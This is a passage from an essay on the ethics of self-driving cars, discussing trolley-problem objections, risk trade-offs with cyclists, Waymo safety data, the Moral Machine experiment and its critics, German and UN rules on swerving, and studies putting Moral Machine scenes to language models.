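Many parts of a self-driving car learn from data, so no programmer writes out each step. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, compare this to training a dog, which learns to sit because its owner rewards it, not because anyone has wired its brain. They are not persuaded by the complaint that trolley cases assume certain outcomes, since a philosopher can easily imagine a switch that works 80 per cent of the time. They object instead to training a car to copy the verdict from a trolley case in a similar crash.

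They imagine two programmers arguing about training data. One wants to include many unavoidable crashes because it is so important that the car does the right thing in them. The other replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving and might get it into more crashes. Suppose that leaving the crash scenarios out leads to two deaths a year in badly handled emergencies, while including them leads to five deaths a year in ordinary driving (these figures are also invented). Anyone who wants to save the most lives should leave them out, even if the car will then occasionally hit five people where it could have hit one. The same principle can therefore require a bystander to throw the switch and a programmer not to train the car to do the equivalent.

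This is the best of the objections, and it counts against any plan to write crash rules case by case. Basl and Behrends cite Lin's 2013 article as an example of the view they reject. That is only partly fair, since Lin cared more about whether makers could defend their reasoning than about which verdict they reached, though his call for crash-optimization does encourage the mistake. Keeling accepts the objection to algorithms that take a description of a crash and return the permitted actions, because they do not fit the way engineers build the cars and they assume knowledge that a car will not have, such as how many people are involved. He would rather use trolley cases to work out what matters, then have philosophers and engineers apply it together during design.

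Lin replies that learning systems still need a goal. In Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives*, he points out that everybody knows what winning means in chess or Go, whereas in ethics people disagree about whether the aim is to save the most lives or to avoid responsibility for killing. He also says there that a pre-programmed moral choice involves forethought and a learned one does not, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion elsewhere that learned decisions are premeditated too. The argument about goals is better, because the two programmers had to agree on an aim before they could argue about how to achieve it.

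### Crosswalks and cyclists

Himmelreich worked with engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research and was surprised that they spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk, which he had thought was an easy question. He explains why he changed his mind in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*. Any car moving faster than walking pace may be unable to avoid a child who runs out at the last second, but nobody wants to travel at walking pace. Engineers therefore have to trade safety against mobility, and small changes in how they program acceleration and braking also affect pollution.

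One driver's habits affect few people, but software may control every car on the road, so "algorithms become policy," as Himmelreich puts it. Engineers also can't avoid the ethical question by copying human drivers, who can be biased. Himmelreich cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones.

Brooks's own post describes similar problems. In one, people are walking in the road because snow has blocked the pavement, and he asks whether a self-driving car should pass them, as a human driver would, or drive slowly behind them. He treats this as a social difficulty, but the car's choice also affects how likely the walkers are to be hurt.

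Ryan Jenkins, a colleague of Lin's at Cal Poly, gives the example of leaving extra room when passing a cyclist, who might fall. The numbers that follow are illustrative. If the car keeps to the middle of its lane, the cyclist has a 4 in a million chance of serious injury and the car's one passenger has a 1 in a million chance. If it moves over towards oncoming traffic, each has a 2 in a million chance. Moving over lowers the combined risk from 5 in a million to 4 in a million but doubles the passenger's risk.

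A car with one passenger will move over if it counts everyone equally, and stay where it is if it gives its passenger more than twice the weight of a cyclist. With two passengers, the total risk is 6 in a million either way, and with three, moving over raises it from 7 to 8 in a million. Someone who agrees with Lin that whoever brings a new risk to the road should bear most of it might want the car to move over even then.

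If cars moved over on ten million such passes, each with one passenger, 20 fewer cyclists and 10 more passengers would be injured. Nobody could say in advance who they would be, and on almost every pass nobody would be hurt. But the people who design a car still decide, with time to think, how it will divide risk among road users, and they owe those users a justification. This part of Lin's claim requires neither certainty nor a forced killing. His talk of targeting and premeditated homicide fits this case less well, as does the distinction between killing and letting die, because the car only shifts small probabilities of injury from one person to another.

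Lin has made much the same point about everyday design. In Stanford CIS's *Morality, ethics of a self-driving car*, he says that some carmakers deny having an ethical problem but constantly make ethical judgements about which objects the car will detect and how it will react to them. Santa Clara University's *Modern variations on the trolley problem* quotes him from The Atlantic, where he called the thought experiment a great teaching tool for engineers new to ethics, but warned that its fame "can shield you from considering a wider range of dilemmas".

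In Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley*, a member of an influential working group on automated driving complained that journalists, regulators and academics asked about whom a car should kill more than about anything else. The group had briefly listed the trolley problem among the biggest barriers to fully automated vehicles.

### Waymo's driverless cars

Google's project became the company Waymo in 2016, and its cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the cars' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same places. The cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

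These results support Brooks's view of what engineers should work on, because improvements this large in ordinary driving will save far more people than any rule for choosing between victims could. The results provide little evidence about whether forced choices occur, since 56.7 million miles is only about 87 lifetimes of driving at the rate assumed earlier, and the comparison includes crashes but not the alternatives the car had. A lower total also does not show how the remaining risk is divided between passengers and everyone else.

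In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked hard from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Braking was the right response, as Chatham would have expected, but it did not prevent the collision. Lin had said this would sometimes happen. US safety regulators opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough beforehand, given that it was passing a school at drop-off time.

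## Whether public votes should guide the car: the Moral Machine debate

The car in Santa Monica could have hit only one person, the child in front of it. Lin opens his 2016 chapter with a car that will kill an eight-year-old girl if it swerves left, an 80-year-old grandmother if it swerves right, and both if it stays on course.

Lin gives several reasons for sparing the girl. She has most of her life ahead of her, she is more innocent than almost any adult, and the grandmother might insist on the sacrifice herself. Against this, he cites the code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that then had more than 430,000 members. They promise not to discriminate by age, race, gender or similar features. A film director may reject adults for a child's part because age matters to the part, but Lin thinks age is not relevant to the crash in that way.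 He considers choosing by age wrong in the same way as choosing by race.

A lasting rule in favour of the young would still be less unfair than a racial rule, because everyone is young at some point and would be protected then. But this grandmother never had that protection, since there were no self-driving cars when she was eight.

Lin is also troubled by both ways of avoiding the choice. Refusing to swerve kills two people when one could have lived, and he adds that there might be 10 or 100 other pedestrians straight ahead. Choosing at random leaves a life to chance when there may be reasons, however distasteful, to prefer one person. His objection to chance is the weaker of the two. A programmer could weigh those reasons in advance, as Lin wants, decide that age should not count, and write a coin toss into the software.

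### How the experiment worked

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their colleagues began putting choices like this to the public on a website called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

Each scene showed two outcomes of an unavoidable crash, and the user clicked on the one they found preferable. In one scene, a car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy inside it.

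Users saw 13 scenes per session. One was entirely random, and the others tested age, gender, fitness, social status, number of characters, and whether the characters were people or pets, with two scenes for each factor. The software also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

This variation let the researchers estimate the effect of each factor separately, by averaging over the others. For age, they subtracted the probability that users spared elderly characters from the probability that they spared young ones, and got 0.49. In a straight choice between young and old, users would therefore spare the young about 74.5 per cent of the time. The figure would be the same if about three quarters of users always spared the young and the rest always spared the old, or if every user spared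 the young about three times in four.

The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Users also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. When the researchers ranked individual characters, criminals came below dogs. In the Scientific American article *Survey Polls the World*, Noah Goodall said that putting dogs before criminals was unethical.

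Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by their pattern of preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin America with France and some territories under French influence, had a stronger preference for sparing the young and a weaker preference for sparing people over pets. Users from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

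Participants chose to take part, and the researchers warned that the sample might not represent each country's population. They thought it was probably close to the population of internet users interested in driverless cars. Forty million decisions leave almost no random error, but they do not correct for bias in who chose to visit the site.

### What connects it to Lin

The article's 32 main references include nothing by Lin, and nothing in it suggests that he inspired the project. But he had already written about similar choices, between young and old, few and many, and passengers and pedestrians. Like Lin, Awad and colleagues argued that society must settle the principles beforehand, however rarely the dilemmas occur. Lin used his cases to bring out reasons, whereas the Moral Machine recorded only which outcome people picked.

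In *The Ethics Behind Driverless Cars*, Scott Simon of the American broadcaster NPR asked Lin about research of this kind, an MIT survey on driverless cars. Simon's example was a car heading for ten pedestrians, much like the scenarios in surveys that three of the Moral Machine researchers had published in *Science*. Lin replied that earlier surveys had also found people split. He added that people may not choose in real life as they do in surveys, and may not know what they want.

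### From votes to decisions

Awad and colleagues described their data as a start to a public conversation. They argued that a solution ethicists agreed on would still be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to buy the cars. In their view, policymakers should therefore know what the public thinks, but need not follow it, and should not treat these results as final. Elsewhere in the article they went further, hoping that a community could decide what is right and make machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

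Three of them had already helped to design a similar system. In 2017 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed software that learns a model of people's preferences from their answers on the Moral Machine. For each new dilemma, it uses the model to work out which option those people would collectively favour, and picks it. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) quotes their claim that this could automate decisions without agreed moral principles, by "aggregating people's opinions on ethical dilemmas".

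Mbrice and colleagues used a related method in their experiment with two raters. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which turns choices between pairs into a score for each option, then trained the driving software to earn high scores.

Voting of this kind can make a divided opinion look unanimous. Suppose 75 per cent of voters would spare the girl and 25 per cent the grandmother. A system that follows the majority would hit the grandmother every time, even if the split were 51 to 49. Lin's complaint about targeting applies here too, because all the harm would fall on the same group in every car that used the system.

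### Whether a majority can settle a moral question

The philosopher LaCroix objects to using such votes as a benchmark, which is a dataset together with a measure of how well software performs on it. A benchmark built from people's answers measures how closely the software agrees with average opinion. Anyone who uses that score to judge how ethical the software is treats opinion as a stand-in for moral fact.

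The philosopher John Harris made a related objection in the 2019 University of Oxford talk *The moral status of so-called moral machines*, arguing that a preference becomes a moral judgement only when someone has weighed the considerations and can give reasons for it. Majorities can be wrong, and he compared the project to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which shape they would prefer. He also complained that the researchers had ignored the law. English courts have refused to accept necessity as a defence to murder since the case of Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a cabin boy. This is a problem for anyone who, like Contissa and colleagues, hopes that necessity might excuse a passenger's selfish setting.

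Harris is right that votes cannot supply the missing argument. The dispute in Lin's case is over whether the girl's extra years are a good reason to spare her, and the fact that three quarters of users spared the young does not resolve it. This is a strong objection to the voting system but a weaker one to the *Nature* article, which mostly treats public opinion as something for policymakers to take into account. For example, a government that plans to ignore age has good reason to find out how many people will object.

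Robin Hill, a computer science lecturer who discusses Lin and the Moral Machine together, makes the same distinction. She finds the survey's insights interesting but calls it descriptive ethics (what people think), not prescriptive ethics (what they ought to do).

### What people choose when equal treatment is an option

In the Moral Machine's crash scenes, users had to pick one of two outcomes and could not say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program cars, and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9 per cent chose it.

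Bigman and Gray pointed out that a website could also force people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might show a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, answered that the wording had made equality attractive. The first two options named whom the car would "kill", while the third did not mention killing. They noted that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions when Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study. Even so, 92.6 per cent wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7 per cent wanted them to ignore status.

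The reply also included unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had moved sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The middle position, which meant treating both groups equally, was the most common for gender and fitness, but most users still favoured the young. The slider positions clearly contradicted the earlier choices only on social status, where users who had spared high-status characters now preferred equality. This evidence is useful, but each slider started at an estimate based on the user's forced choices, and that starting point may have influenced where users left it.

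The preference for saving more lives seems to hold despite the change of format. According to the reply, the number of lives was the only question in Bigman and Gray's survey on which equal treatment was not the most common answer. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, takes the supplementary figures for the second study to show the opposite, with 81.6 per cent preferring equal treatment to saving the larger group. His reading is doubtful because Bigman and Gray named lawfulness as the only substantial departure from their first study, and a reversal on the number of lives would have been a much bigger one.

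"Equal treatment" also leaves open what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced it with three specific rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Their 102 participants chose the impartial option 76 per cent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67 per cent when it was random choice and 61 per cent when it was alternation. Ninety per cent of answers were impartial on gender, but only 41 per cent were on age, and the rest favoured the young. The sample was small, but the results suggest that the preference for children is not just a product of the forced choice.

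Staying on course does not help in Lin's case, because it kills both people. Paulo and colleagues consider a similar case, with a mother and child, and suggest first ruling out the option that kills both and then choosing at random between the others. This answers Lin's objection to refusing to choose, so only his weaker objection to deciding by chance remains.

None of these studies covers the decisions that cars usually make. Moral Machine users knew exactly who would die, an assumption that "The Moral Machine Experiment" acknowledges is technologically unrealistic. Hölzer says that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or status, and sometimes miscount the people in front of them. Brooks had also doubted that cars could make such distinctions, and Roff had stressed that cars act on uncertain information. A person's choice to spare a girl from certain death does not show how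 much extra risk they think a passenger should accept to give a cyclist more room.

### What the law allows

In June 2017, before the Moral Machine results appeared, the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules. As iMOVE Australia summarizes them, cars must put human life first and, when a crash is unavoidable, may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Awad and colleagues noted that the public agreed with the commission about human life but disagreed about age. They warned that a government that gives children no special protection must explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

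The commission neither required nor ruled out programming a car to sacrifice a few people to save many, but it said that those involved in creating a traffic risk "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". This resembles Lin's suggestion that whoever introduces a risk should bear most of it. It also limits what a car may do to save its passengers, regardless of how many people would be saved or sacrificed.

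Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving made part of this binding. According to Hölzer, a car's accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm, must give human life the highest priority, and must not weigh lives by personal characteristics if it cannot avoid endangering them. So in Lin's case, the car could not use age to decide whom to save. The duty to reduce harm seems to favour swerving, since that saves one of the two, but the Act does not specify which way to swerve.

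United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, is stricter about swerving. A car may swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking, does not cause a collision with another road user, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. This rules out steering into one person to save five, as in the trolley problem. Read literally, the regulation also forbids Lin's car from swerving into either pedestrian, although both will otherwise die.

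Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz but wrote as a doctoral student, concludes that a car should brake by default, because it can seldom predict the results of a swerve well enough to justify it. Chatham gives the same advice, which Hölzer supports with a legal argument. It suits ordinary crashes better than the rare ones in which swerving would clearly save lives.

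Paulo and Kirchmair would still give public opinion a role. In their book on regulating such dilemmas, they hold that a policy is better supported the more closely it fits both public preferences and established moral theories, and they use human rights to break ties. Surveys give conflicting results on age, and moral theories conflict too. Kantian ethics forbids choosing by age, while utilitarianism favours people with more years to live. Paulo and Kirchmair break this tie with the right to non-discrimination and conclude that age should be ignored. Hölzer, in a review of the book, replies that this right may only restate a moral argument already on one side of the tie.

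### Putting the scenes to language models

In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave Moral Machine scenes to large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, and told them to answer as people of different backgrounds. The models' choices differed more between these personas than real people's choices differ between the same groups, and political identity had the largest effect.

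Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model versions on up to 10,000 scenes each. For each one, he calculated the nine effects that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people, then measured the distance between the two sets of figures. A tenfold increase in a model's size reduced the distance by about 21 per cent.

Takemoto describes this as an improvement in moral judgement, but he measured closeness to the average Moral Machine user. The human effect for age is 0.49, so a model that ignored age, as German law requires of a car, would have a distance of at least 0.49 from that average even if it matched people on everything else.
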